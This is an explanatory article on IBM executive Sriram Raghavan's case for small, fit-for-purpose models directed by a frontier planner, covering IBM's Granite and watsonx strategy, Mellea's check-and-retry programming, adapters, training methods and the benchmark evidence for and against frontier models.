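# Sriram Raghavan on small, fit-for-purpose models and frontier-scale AI

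## What Raghavan argues, and how it serves IBM's strategy

Sriram Raghavan is a computer scientist and executive at IBM, the American company that sells business software, consulting and mainframe computers. In talks and interviews since 2024, he has argued that companies will get most of their value from AI by combining their own data with several small, cheap models, each suited to a task. In his fullest account, one very large model plans the work and the small ones carry it out. IBM builds small models, gives them away and sells the software and services around them, so his argument also supports IBM's sales pitch.

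Raghavan earned a doctorate in database systems at Stanford and went straight to IBM, according to the host who introduced him at the University of Notre Dame in October 2025 (ThinkND, *RISE AI, Part 7*). The host said he had been at IBM for twenty-five years. Sustainability Magazine (2025) says he joined in 2004, which fits better with the "more than two decades" in his official biography, IBM's *Sriram Raghavan*. He began at the company's Almaden laboratory in the United States, later directed its research lab in India, and then became vice president in charge of AI at IBM Research. By late May 2026, the biography listed a new job: general manager of IBM Software in India and of the Software Innovation Lab, a worldwide group that works with IBM Research to turn its results into products. The move was probably recent, since Eye on AI's podcast episode *Why IBM Is Betting Everything on Small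 AI Models* (2026), released on 19 April, still introduced him as vice president of AI.

Raghavan is discussing language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue or answer the text a user gives them. They read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge by the token. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Some models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, on each piece of text, which makes them cheaper to run than their full size suggests. One IBM model that Raghavan described at Notre Dame has three billion parameters, of which 800 million are active.

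A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general models, and customers can usually use it only through its developer's paid interface. Raghavan calls a model small if it has roughly ten billion active parameters or fewer and runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) or even a laptop. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. IBM's own Granite models are mostly small and have open weights.

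### The argument of October 2025

Raghavan explains his position most fully in his Notre Dame talk. The talk can be dated to 7 October 2025 because he told the audience that IBM had announced a partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that day. The transcript is machine-generated and gets some names wrong, but the reasoning is easy to follow.

Raghavan started from an MIT finding, then in the news, that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail. He granted that companies were struggling and blamed the pace of change. Within about two years, vendors had gone from offering them text generators to assistants and then agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose steps and call software tools in pursuit of a goal. Few firms had had time to build the systems and working habits that any of these require.

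His first proposition was that no company would ever get by on "this one magic model that rules the world", because businesses have too many different needs. They will want "multiple trusted fit for purpose models of different sizes and complexity". A model is fit for purpose when someone has chosen or adapted it for a defined task, with a size, cost and place of deployment to suit. He thought nobody disputed this proposition any longer. It is easy to accept, since a firm that sorts millions of routine emails and also drafts the occasional merger analysis has little reason to pay the same price per token for both. But the proposition only supports using a variety of models, and leaves open how many of them should be small.

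Raghavan's second proposition was that if every company can eventually get the same models, the advantage will go to firms that use their own records, which competitors cannot buy. One way to use them is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. But Raghavan added that a company need not put its data into a model. It can instead use retrieval, in which software searches the company's documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. He mentioned retrieval as one technique among many and warned that it is harder to get right than it sounds.

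That concession matters because a frontier model can take in retrieved documents as readily as a small one can. The point about data is therefore a good reason to invest in search, cleaning and access rights, but a weaker reason to prefer any particular size of model. Size is more relevant when a firm wants to fine-tune, which is cheaper on a small model with open weights, or when it refuses to send its records to an outside supplier.

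Raghavan's case for small models themselves relied on cost and on the way agents divide up work. When a task is specific enough, he said, a small model comes very close to a large one, and if it falls short by 0.02 on a benchmark but costs a fiftieth as much, "an enterprise will take it every day". The fiftieth was an illustration, but he also gave a measured example from a Stanford test of how well models follow instructions. By his account, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick beat IBM's nine-billion-parameter Granite model by 0.02 but needed four of Nvidia's H100 processors, while Granite could run on one less powerful card. He chose the chart showing this from what he called twenty-five pages of results, and it covers only one skill. He also said that when a task was thought to need a large model, small models were catching up within three or four months.

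Raghavan thinks agents strengthen the case for small models because they break a job into pieces, and he cited an Nvidia paper that makes the same argument. A single model that handles a customer's complaint from start to finish has to be good at every step. An agent can split the work into steps, such as finding the order, checking the refund policy and drafting a reply, so a model that is good at only one or two of them can still be used for those.

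Raghavan would still use a large model to split up the work. The usual summary of his position, that he prefers small models to large ones, leaves this out. He expects companies to build agents around "a big model that knows how to plan and orchestrate", with a collection of small models doing the individual tasks. The frontier model would keep the hardest part of the job but handle less of the volume.

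He said some of IBM's clients already work this way. They build a first demonstration on the largest model available to show that the task can be done. When they move on to a pilot, they ask their engineers to get the same results while sending as few tokens as possible to the largest model, because each of those tokens costs money. Raghavan was answering a questioner who had suggested that the best agents use GPUs the least, and he agreed. He also admitted that nobody yet knows exactly which work belongs in a language model and which should be done by ordinary program code. The talk was named after generative computing, IBM's answer to that problem.

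In the talk, Raghavan predicted that the "middle bucket" of models, between small and frontier, would disappear. These are open models too large to run well on a single GPU, which he put at 100 to 200 billion parameters and about four GPUs. He expected them to be "squeezed from both sides" as small models improve and frontier models take the rest of the market. He called this his intuition and gave no date.

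The boundary is less clear than those numbers suggest. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, which puts it in the middle bucket. But according to ITPro's *There is no law of computer science*, it can run on a single H100, so its hardware needs are close to those of a small model. Raghavan defined the class mainly by hardware, so the fairest reading of his forecast is that companies will stop running open models that need several processors.

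Raghavan also said that enterprises are reluctant to deploy hundreds of models. They want to settle on one family, certify it, install it, and then adjust its behaviour for each use. In practice, "multiple models" may mean a handful of approved ones with adaptations on top, rather than a separate model for every task, and the supplier of the approved family holds a strong position.

### From Granite 3.0 to the end of 2026

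Raghavan's argument was narrower a year earlier. In October 2024 IBM (2024) released Granite 3.0, whose main language models had eight billion and two billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows free commercial use. In an interview that month, SiliconANGLE's *Boosting business ROI* (2024), Raghavan promoted them as "workhorse models" for the routine components of business software: summarising, classifying, and answering questions from retrieved documents. He made the case in terms of return on investment, saying that clients wanted the most efficient way to get a result and that the new models were meant to provide it. The published account of the interview does not describe a frontier model doing the planning.

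He made the same argument the following February, when IBM (2025) launched Granite 3.2 and quoted him on companies getting powerful results "without excessive spend on compute". The release applied this idea within a single model by letting users switch step-by-step reasoning on for hard questions and off for easy ones, since reasoning uses computing power that many tasks do not need.

Raghavan added an argument about access with the slogan "small is the new big". In an interview with Mark Hinkle, co-founder of the organisation All Things AI, he said that small models on standard hardware let developers take part who could never afford a large installation. All Things Open's *Why small models are making a big impact in AI accessibility* summarises the interview. He tied this argument to open licences and to IBM's publication of details about its training data. The slogan is probably one source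 of the simplified version of his views, because it omits the large model that plans, which appears in the Notre Dame talk, given on the day IBM acquired a frontier partner.

The published description of the April 2026 podcast puts the case more starkly. It says IBM's answer is that a company doesn't need a massive model for world-class results, and that Raghavan believes small, efficient models are "the only sustainable path" for enterprises that run AI across a mix of their own and rented machines. It also says he thinks the quality of training data now matters more than size, and that the parameter count is becoming the wrong way to measure a model. The producers wrote the description to attract listeners, so it is weak evidence that he had given up on the frontier planner he described six months earlier. The point about parameter counts does fit the talk, where he was already classifying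 models by the hardware they need.

Raghavan's most recent interview, Business Standard's *AI will create more software, transform developers' roles* (2026), appeared on 2 November. He spoke about a world with up to two billion AI agents, where AI writes half the code. He expects more software than ever, and he expects developers to spend their time reviewing and directing. Asked whether security worries about new frontier models were making companies cautious, he talked about using AI in cyber defence and did not take the opportunity to recommend small models. These remarks neither revise nor restate his view of model size, so the October 2025 talk remains the best guide to it.

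Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, goes further than Raghavan. At IBM's Think conference in May 2025, ITPro reported, Krishna told the audience they would have to build special-purpose models of between three and 20 billion parameters, compared with 300 or 500 billion for the big general models. He said general models would not unlock the value of company data, 99 percent of which AI had never touched, and that "Smaller models are now more accurate than larger models". At Notre Dame, Raghavan claimed only that small models nearly match large ones on well-defined tasks, and he saw a permanent role for frontier models. A benchmark on which large models win comfortably would count against Krishna's claim but not against most of Raghavan's.

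### Free models, paid platform

IBM charges nothing for the Granite models and earns revenue from what it sells around them. Deccan Herald's *IBM releases new AI models for businesses as GenAI competition heats up* (2024) contrasted this approach with that of rivals such as Microsoft, which charge customers for access to their models. IBM publishes Granite openly and sells watsonx, a platform that helps companies run models in data centres after customising them. The platform has since grown to cover building agents and governing their use, and it is not tied to Granite. In remarks to investors in January 2026, IBM listed Granite, other companies' models and open models from Meta and Mistral as equally valid choices for its clients, and recommended smaller models "where they make sense".

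The product that depends most directly on Raghavan's first proposition is watsonx Orchestrate, which connects agents, models and business processes, because a company with only one model has little to orchestrate. IBM made Raghavan's argument to investors in the autumn of 2025, saying that orchestration would be critical because enterprises would run a variety of models to balance cost against performance. It argued similarly in its remarks on the first quarter of 2026, saying that in a "multi-model world" clients need to route work between models, manage their agents and keep the whole arrangement under control.

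Most of IBM's generative AI business comes from consulting. By the end of 2025 IBM had accumulated over $12.5 billion in generative AI software sales and consulting contracts since it began reporting the figure in 2023, and consulting accounted for more than $10.5 billion of that. The argument about data serves this side of the company especially well, because a firm that wants to use its records will often need outside help to find, clean and connect them. Raghavan told SiliconANGLE in 2024 that Granite did well on IBM's internal tests of outsourced business processes because of the work IBM had put into the data, and that this let its consultants offer clients something distinctive. Craig Le Clair, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive in October 2025 that IBM was struggling to win developers' attention against the big cloud companies and that its success would come from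 its consulting arm, which handles the difficult integration work.

The third part of the business is deployment on machines that the client controls. Banks, hospitals and governments often cannot or do not want to send their records to an outside service. They can install an open-weight model in their own data centre, and a small one needs far less hardware. Customers cannot download most frontier models. IBM's product page, *Granite*, advertises the current generation, Granite 4.2, for secure use on a client's own premises. IBM also owns Red Hat, whose software runs applications across private and rented computers, so IBM earns money when clients keep AI in-house. Krishna told CIO Dive early in 2026 that within three to five years he expects half of all enterprise use of AI to run in private clouds or companies' own data centres, and the other half to go to public models.

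IBM has also secured a share of that other half. Under a partnership of 7 October 2025, IBM (2025) agreed to build Anthropic's Claude into some of its software, beginning with a new programming tool, and the two companies published a joint guide to building agents securely. The tool, first called Project Bob, applies Raghavan's recommendation on a small scale. When unveiling it, IBM (2025) said the tool moved work between leading models from several developers, including Claude. By January, IBM was telling investors that the tool used Claude and Mistral as frontier models and Granite for smaller ones, and routed work between them to optimise cost and performance.

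IBM reports that Bob makes its own staff 45 percent more productive on average. It gave that figure for 6,000 users in October 2025 and again for more than 20,000 in January. The figure is based on self-reports from employees of the company that sells Bob. Bob can also call on Claude when needed, so even an independent measurement of the gain would be weak evidence about small models.

Larger models can bring IBM business even when clients run them on their own hardware. In October 2026, *IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) reported Krishna's claim that open-source software developed by IBM, Red Hat and Google lets clients run large models at a fifth to a tenth of the usual cost. IBM would have little reason to make large models cheaper if its business depended only on small ones.

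IBM therefore benefits more from clients using many models than from clients using small ones. It profits when they pay for its platform and consultants to make those models work together, whatever their size. It would suffer if one frontier model became so good and so cheap that a company could buy it directly from the developer and need nothing else. The most money depends on Raghavan's first proposition, which also needs the least evidence from benchmarks.

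IBM's commercial motive neither proves nor refutes Raghavan's argument, and the frontier developers, who charge by the token, have an equally clear interest in the opposite view. IBM's motive is a reason to look for evidence that the company neither produced nor paid for, and some of the friendliest coverage doesn't meet that standard. SiliconANGLE's October 2024 interview came from theCUBE, its video studio, which was a paid media partner for the IBM event where the interview took place. SiliconANGLE disclosed this and stated that sponsors have no editorial control.

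In theCUBE Research's *IBM's Granite 3.0* (2024), the same media group's analysts repeated IBM's claim that Granite can run at up to 90 percent lower cost than larger models, first attributing it to IBM and a few lines later stating it as fact. The following February, they wrote in an update that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap open-weight models, had validated IBM's strategy. DeepSeek's results showed that a capable model could cost much less than people had assumed, but they did not involve Granite and had no bearing on how a company should divide its work between small models and a frontier one.

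## How small models are made to do a larger model's work

IBM's engineers get more out of small models mainly by giving them less to do at once. Raghavan calls this approach generative computing. A programmer treats the language model as one component that ordinary code calls, instead of writing it long instructions as if to a person. IBM Research has released a free Python programming library for this called Mellea (spelled "Melia" in the transcript of the Notre Dame talk). It works with models from any developer, so a company can use the same techniques on a frontier model.

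### Shorter prompts, more code

Raghavan complained in the talk, which ThinkND published, that most agents today are "just massive, massive prompts". He showed a prompt from GPT Researcher that told the model not to hallucinate because the author's career depended on it. Developers arrive at such wording by trial and error on one model, and it often works less well on the next version. He thinks long prompts are much of the reason companies believe they need large models, since it takes a large model to follow several pages of instructions.

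The first remedy is to split the prompt. Suppose a shop's prompt tells a model to read a customer's message, find the purchase date, refuse a refund after thirty days and otherwise draft an approval. A developer can replace this with a short model call that extracts the date, a line of code that counts the days, and a second model call that drafts the appropriate reply. The thirty-day rule is now in the code, so the model cannot misapply it. Raghavan generally advises keeping this "if this, then that" logic out of the model, because language models handle it badly, while Python executes it exactly and programmers can test it.

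This also takes some work away from the frontier model that he wants to use as a planner. If a developer knows the steps in advance, code can run them in order without a planner. A planner is useful for requests whose steps nobody can write down beforehand.

Raghavan's evidence came from two agents that IBM uses internally. The first, a compliance agent, used a huge prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Llama performed well with it, but an eight-billion-parameter model reached 33 percent accuracy. After his team rewrote the agent with Mellea, the small model performed about as well as Llama. The second agent had five prompts of about seven pages each. The team rewrote one of them, and on that prompt the small model matched OpenAI's o4-mini and a model transcribed as "GPT-4.0", probably GPT-4o.

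He did not say how many cases either test contained, and IBM's pages on Mellea and Granite give no number. If the compliance test had 30 cases, a score of 33 percent would mean ten correct answers, and luck could have moved it by about 17 points in either direction. With 1,000 cases, the margin would be about three points.

Rewriting the prompt also improved Llama's results, and Raghavan did not make clear whether the small model matched Llama's old score or its new one. If it matched the old one, the larger model still leads when both get the better program. In the second agent, four of the five prompts stayed as they were, so the result does not show that a small model could run the whole agent. The two cases are decent evidence that a company should rewrite a bad prompt before it pays for a bigger model, but much weaker evidence that the bigger model would not improve the results further.

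### Ask, check, retry

Once a job is in pieces, a program can check each piece. Mellea's basic pattern for this is instruct, validate, repair. The program sends the model an instruction and tests the answer against a list of requirements. If the answer fails, the program tries again, usually with feedback on what went wrong. If no answer passes within the number of tries the developer allows, the program can return a draft anyway or report an error.

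Raghavan's example was an email to Olivia, written from a few notes, that had to be entirely in lowercase. One line of Python can check this by comparing the text with a lowercase copy of itself, with almost no computation and without error, though many developers would ask a second model to do it. Other requirements need judgement. Hendrik Strobelt, one of Mellea's two lead engineers, gave IBM Research the example of a party invitation that must be engaging and no longer than 100 words. Code can count the words, but judging whether the invitation is engaging takes a person or another model call.

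His colleague Nathan Fulton said in the same interview that a 10 percent failure rate is unacceptable when nobody knows where the failures will occur. If the program reports its failures, it can pass those cases to a person or a larger model.

The arithmetic looks very good for small models. Suppose each try succeeds 60 percent of the time, the tries are independent and the check is perfect. All three tries fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, so the loop succeeds 93.6 percent of the time. It takes 1.56 tries on average because it stops at the first success. If a small model costs a fiftieth as much as a large one, as in Raghavan's illustration, those tries cost about 3 percent as much as one call to the large model.

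An unreliable check limits how much retrying can help. Iyengar (2026), of Microsoft Research India, derives the exact formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. Let *p* be the chance that a try is right, *t* the share of right answers that the check accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. The probability that a try is both right and accepted is *a* = *tp*, and the probability that it is accepted, whether right or wrong, is *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). After up to *N* tries, the chance of returning a right answer is (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*). The second factor approaches 1 as *N* increases, but the first stays the same, so the chance of returning a right answer can never exceed *a*/*s*.

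According to IBM Research's *Building AI more like software*, the company's three-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 model gets 51 percent balanced accuracy when prompted to judge whether an answer meets its requirements, and 84 percent after extra training for that job. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good answers accepted and the share of bad answers rejected, so a coin toss would get 50 percent. The table applies the formula to a model that is right 60 percent of the time, assuming that the checker is equally good at accepting good answers and rejecting bad ones.

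| Check | Right answer within three tries | Wrong answer accepted | Failure reported | Ceiling with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 94% | 0% | 6% | 100% |
| 84% accurate | 82% | 10% | 8% | 89% |
| 51% accurate | 53% | 34% | 12% | 61% |

The loop is clearly worth running with the better checker, although about one in nine of the answers it returns is still wrong. A company with only the prompted checker would do better to skip the check and take the model's first answer, which is right 60 percent of the time. The 84 percent figure may also overstate how well the checker works. IBM measured it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, such as word limits, and a requirement like "engaging" is harder to judge.

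The other doubtful assumption is that the tries are independent. If the 60 percent means that a model always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the other four, retrying gains nothing. Real models fall between this case and full independence. Iyengar found that an eight-billion-parameter Llama solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. Ten independent tries would raise that to 96 percent, but the figure based on the model's record on each problem was 61 percent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

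Even the lowercase email can run into this. IBM's tutorial warns that the example might fail because the name "Olivia" has a capital letter, and a model that always capitalizes the name will fail on every try. By Raghavan's rule, the sensible fix is a line of code that converts the finished email to lowercase.

Mellea's *generative programming*, a page from a developer's copy of the toolkit's documentation, therefore overstates the case when it says that the probability of meeting the requirements approaches 1 as the number of allowed tries grows. That holds only if the model has some chance of success on every task and the check never passes a bad answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown that wrong answers which pass the check limit the accuracy of retrying, however many attempts are allowed. When they counted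 the harm such answers do, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Adding judges only partly solves the problem, since a third of the wrong answers in one of Iyengar's mathematics tests fooled at least six of eight model judges.

### Adapters

The training that raised IBM's checker from 51 to 84 percent produced an adapter, a small add-on that adds one function to a model without changing its original parameters. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). IBM offers adapters for checking requirements, rewriting search queries, spotting unsupported statements and adding citations, among other jobs. Mellea presents each one to developers as an ordinary Python function. Raghavan compared them to software libraries that a program loads only when it needs them.

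A company that has approved a single family of models can therefore install one small model and switch between a dozen adapters instead of hosting a dozen models.

Switching between adapters used to be slow because the model had to process the document again from the start for each new adapter. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it reads so that it doesn't have to read the text again, but an ordinary adapter changes how the model computes those results, so it can't reuse the stored ones. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes IBM's solution, an adapter that takes effect only from the point where the program calls it, so it can reuse everything the base model has already stored.

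Suppose five adapters each examine a 10,000-token contract and write 100 tokens about it. Ordinary adapters would have to store results for 50,500 tokens in total. Activated adapters reuse the results the base model has already stored for the contract's 10,000 tokens and add results for only 500 more. They cannot share results for the tokens they write, so they save the most storage when the documents are long and the answers short, as in most checking.

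### More computation for each answer

Retrying is one form of inference-time scaling, which means using more computation on each answer. Kate Soule, who directs product management for Granite, told the analyst firm RedMonk in 2025 that IBM saw a lot of value in running a small model several times instead of calling a very large model once. Another form is letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

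The switch for turning reasoning off, which came with Granite 3.2, can save a lot of time. In *Bringing reasoning to Granite*, Cox and Soule described asking DeepSeek's reasoning model where Rome is. It took up to 50.9 seconds, while an earlier DeepSeek model without reasoning gave nearly the same answer in 11.2 seconds. IBM's *Granite 4.2* also lists a low-effort setting in the current models for simpler questions.

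According to Eye on AI's description of Raghavan's April 2026 podcast, these methods let an eight-billion-parameter model match GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on code and mathematics benchmarks. Those two models date from 2024, so this would put the small model level with the frontier of about two years earlier. Code and mathematics are also the fields where answers are easiest to check.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) measured how much the checking matters on 100 tasks that models had to carry out by typing commands into a computer. On a single try, Tmax-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, solved 55 percent and the much stronger GLM-5.2 solved 73 percent. With 32 tries, and the benchmark's own grader to recognise a success, the small model solved 84 percent and the large one 92 percent. A small model with many tries can therefore beat a large model with one if something reliable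 picks out the right attempt.

They then removed the grader and had each model choose the best of 32 attempts by another small model. A random choice would be right 42 percent of the time and a perfect one 85 percent. Tmax-9B was right 55 percent of the time and GLM-5.2 was right 65 percent. The small models were also worse at predicting whether they would succeed, which makes it risky to let them decide when to call for help. For work that code cannot check, it may make more sense to have a small model write the drafts and a large one choose between them. Raghavan did not give the frontier model this role in his talk.

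### What "small" means in Granite

Methods that call a model many times need one that is cheap to run, and IBM designed Granite 4.0, released in October 2025, to keep running costs low. Most language models are transformers, which compare every token in a text with the others. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons, and the stored results take up more memory as the text grows. Mamba-2, a newer design, reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work. Transformers are still better at some tasks, such as learning from examples in the prompt.

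Granite 4.0 combines Mamba-2 and transformer layers in a nine-to-one ratio. Soule and Bergmann write in *IBM Granite 4.0* that this can cut memory use by more than 70 percent when a model handles long documents and many users at once.

Raghavan said the largest of these models, Granite-4.0-H-Small, had "less than ten billion" parameters. Soule and Bergmann list 32 billion, of which nine billion are active, so he was evidently quoting the active count. That count is a fair guide to the computation each token needs, but the whole model has to fit in memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes, more than the 48 on the Nvidia L40S card he mentioned. The model fits on that card only if it is first compressed to about one byte per parameter. His comparison with Llama 4 Maverick needs the same correction, since Maverick's 402 billion parameters are its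 total and should be compared with Granite's 32 billion.

IBM dropped the hybrid design from its main language models in the next generation. According to IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, published in April 2026, the new models are plain transformers that use all their parameters on every token, and the eight-billion-parameter version matches or beats the old 32-billion one on IBM's own tests. Six months of better data and training made this possible, which is good support for Raghavan's view that small models catch up quickly. The result also suggests that the hybrid design mainly saved memory and did little to improve answers.

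Granite 4.2 followed in August 2026, and *Granite 4.2 Language Models* was still the newest language collection on IBM's list on 1 December. Its models have three, eight and 30 billion parameters, and all have built-in reasoning. The 30-billion model uses every parameter on every token, which puts it at about three times Raghavan's limit of about ten billion active parameters. In IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, the company recommends keeping its larger models for deeper reasoning and complex coding.

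### Does IBM distil?

Many developers make small models capable by distillation, training them on a larger model's outputs. According to the podcast description, Raghavan explains why IBM instead trains Granite directly with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. For Granite 4.1, IBM used 16 attempts per problem.

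His two main reasons were that IBM wants to know where its training data came from and wants to keep control of safety training. Cox and Soule made the second argument in early 2025, when IBM taught an eight-billion-parameter Granite model to reason without using a large model as its teacher. They reported that the small models DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model got worse at general tasks, while Granite kept its general performance and its resistance to hostile prompts. But direct training has side effects too. In Granite 4.1, a round of training on human preferences lowered the models' mathematics scores, and IBM had to add another round to restore them.

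The claim holds for how IBM taught that model to reason, but not for everything IBM builds. At Notre Dame, Raghavan said his team made the Granite Guardian safety models by "distilling and tuning them from a general purpose LLM".

The main Granite models were also trained on other models' output. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* from December 2025, IBM names five models it used to generate training data. They include two Mixtral models from the French company Mistral, one from Microsoft's Phi family and a 34-billion-parameter Granite model for code. IBM used this data to teach reasoning, instruction following and harmlessness, among other things. Training a smaller model on a larger one's answers is distillation in the ordinary sense, even if reinforcement learning follows. IBM has continued the practice on a large scale, and Granite 4.2's training included a trillion tokens of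 synthetic code.

Training Granite on Mixtral's output weakens the argument about data sources more than the one about safety. Raghavan told the Notre Dame audience that companies now get models from outside suppliers and "God knows what they trained it on". IBM can tell its clients that Mixtral generated some of Granite's training data, but Mistral has never published a list of the data Mixtral was trained on.

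## Whether companies still need frontier models

People who favor using a frontier model for most of a company's work usually start by pointing to cases nobody planned for. A developer can split a routine refund into small model calls and a few lines of code because it follows known rules. But a request for money back on a gift from someone who has since died fits no branch of that code, and a more capable general model is more likely to handle it sensibly. Long tasks are also hard to plan for. Frontier agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a developer cannot write out the steps beforehand because each one depends on the result of the last.

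Raghavan would also use a frontier model to plan such work, so the dispute is about which models should carry out the steps. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data workflows in five fields, gives some support for using large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest overall, 7.7 to 10 points above the next three models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 197 model calls per task, against 82 for Opus, and did not score higher, so a low price per token is a poor guide to the price of a finished job.

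A single general model is also easier to maintain. The company has one supplier to vet and one model's behavior to learn, whereas a dozen tuned models need new tests, and sometimes new training, whenever the work changes. Tuning can be expensive too. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), researchers at Walmart compared a tuned version of RoBERTa, a small language model of an older type, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at sorting survey answers into 16 topics. RoBERTa scored 96 and GPT-3.5 scored 79 on a scale that accounts for both missed and incorrect labels. But having people label the examples for RoBERTa cost an estimated $11,000 or so, while GPT-3.5 sorted roughly 10,000 answers for $16 to $44. Walmart would have to sort at least 2.5 million answers before RoBERTa's lower running costs made up for the cost of labelling.

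GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the accuracy gap is only of historical interest. A company today could ask a frontier model to label the examples, but it would then need the large model to make the small one.

The last argument is that each new generation may overtake a model that a company tuned last year. On *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which tests whether agents can answer questions from documents, Claude Opus 4.5 got 46.6 percent right and Opus 4.6 got 57.1 percent. A customer could get the improvement by changing the model name in their software, though the cost per question also rose from $5.34 to $8.61. Small models improve too, as with Granite 4.1, but a company that tuned the old model has to tune the new one to benefit.

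### Cheaper models from the same developers

Raghavan's division of the market into small, middle and frontier models leaves out the cheaper general models that frontier developers also sell, which many companies will find easier to use than any of the three. Anthropic offers Claude in Opus, Sonnet and Haiku tiers, in descending order of price. A customer who picks Sonnet over Opus saves money without hosting or tuning anything.

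A cheaper model sometimes performs as well as a more expensive one. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a much larger model than Anthropic had released before, scored 88.0 percent on business case questions, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4 percent. A more expensive model can even do worse if it doesn't suit the software around it. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which takes its tasks from real workplace sessions, some expensive Claude set-ups did poorly, although the same Claude model often completed the same tasks in other agent software. The best combination of model and software scored 0.663, which left plenty of room for improvement at every price.

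The gap between tiers can be very wide on harder work. *KlinikeBench* (2026) has models play a clinician who must question a patient, use tools and reach a diagnosis. The last column of the table shows the cost of a task divided by the success rate.

| Model | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | $0.30 | $1.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8% | $0.20 | $0.69 |
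| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.9% | $0.09 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.5% | $0.02 | $0.27 |

Luna delivers the most successes per dollar, but it fails more than nine times in ten, and someone has to find those failures. Opus 5.5 nearly matched Opus 5 for two-thirds of the price, which is the kind of saving Raghavan describes, but achieved without a small model.

### The evidence Raghavan cites

The finding that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail, which Raghavan cited at the start of his Notre Dame talk, supports neither side. It comes from a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. According to passages that Kinney quotes in *If 95% of gen AI pilots fail, what do the 5% know?*, the MIT researchers thought that success depended on the companies' approach and did not seem to depend on model quality or regulation. Their main complaint was that most systems do not retain feedback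 or improve with use. Successful buyers insisted on tools customised for a particular process, which sounds like "fit for purpose" but does not require a small model.

Raghavan supported his claim that small models do very well on specific tasks by pointing to a Salesforce benchmark for customer relationship management (CRM), the software that sales and service staff use. He probably meant the one that Mitchell (2024) described in *Salesforce Unveils a "World First" Innovation to Optimize GenAI Implementations*. That benchmark tested 15 models on 11 tasks, such as summarising calls and drafting emails, and graded the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 4, according to Salesforce's *Creating the World’s First LLM Benchmark for CRM*.

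A difference of 0.02 on that scale would be far too small for the graders to notice. In the three tasks where Salesforce checked agreement, two people agreed on whether an answer was good or bad 79 percent of the time on average, but only 62 percent for suggested replies to customers. The AI judge agreed with people 68 percent of the time.

Raghavan's "one fiftieth the cost" may come from Salesforce too. Salesforce's *How to Fast-Track Your AI Use Cases for CRM* warns that a 50-fold difference in cost would probably ruin the business case for summarising half a million calls a quarter. That figure is also an illustration, but the guide gives a better rule than Raghavan's. It tells customers to discard every model that scores below 3 ("good") before comparing prices. When one customer did this for call summaries, most models passed, but the only cheap one among them was the 12-billion-parameter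 Mistral NeMo.

By contrast, most models scored below 3 when they had to act as the "brain" of an agent, and the only cheap one that passed was xLAM, which Salesforce had built for the purpose. The benchmark results therefore fit Raghavan's design quite well, in which small models write summaries and a stronger one directs the work, although xLAM suggests that a cheap specialist can do some of the directing too. The models are from 2024, so the rankings are out of date.

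The Stanford result is solid but narrow. Soule and Bergmann report that Granite-4.0-H-Small beat every open-weight model except Llama 4 Maverick at following instructions, but that comparison excludes the frontier models that customers can only rent. Opper's *Granite 4.0 H Small* lists results for the same model from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The model scored 32 percent on IFBench, another test of following instructions, 17 percent on a simulation of telecom customer service and 2 percent on difficult command-line tasks. A phone company that had seen only the Stanford chart would expect too much of the model. Splitting the work up as IBM recommends might raise those scores, but the Stanford chart doesn't show that it would.

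Raghavan's third outside source, the Nvidia paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), argues without experiments of its own that small models are powerful enough for most agent tasks, suit them better and cost less. An agent uses only a narrow range of a model's abilities and needs answers in a strict format that other software can read, which a small model can learn through cheap fine-tuning. Nvidia's researchers estimate that running a seven-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They also describe how a company can switch by recording its agent's calls to the large model, removing private data, grouping similar requests and fine-tuning a small model on each group, with 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb.

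Nvidia's researchers answer the objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation by saying that developers can tune the small one, give it more computation per answer and feed it simpler subtasks. All three remedies also work on larger models, at a higher price, so the reply suggests that small models can be adequate, but not that they can match large ones. The researchers are more candid about costs, conceding that a specialised model is harder to keep busy than a general one shared by many users, that calculations often omit the staff who maintain it, and that "the jury is still out" on whether these expenses cancel the savings.

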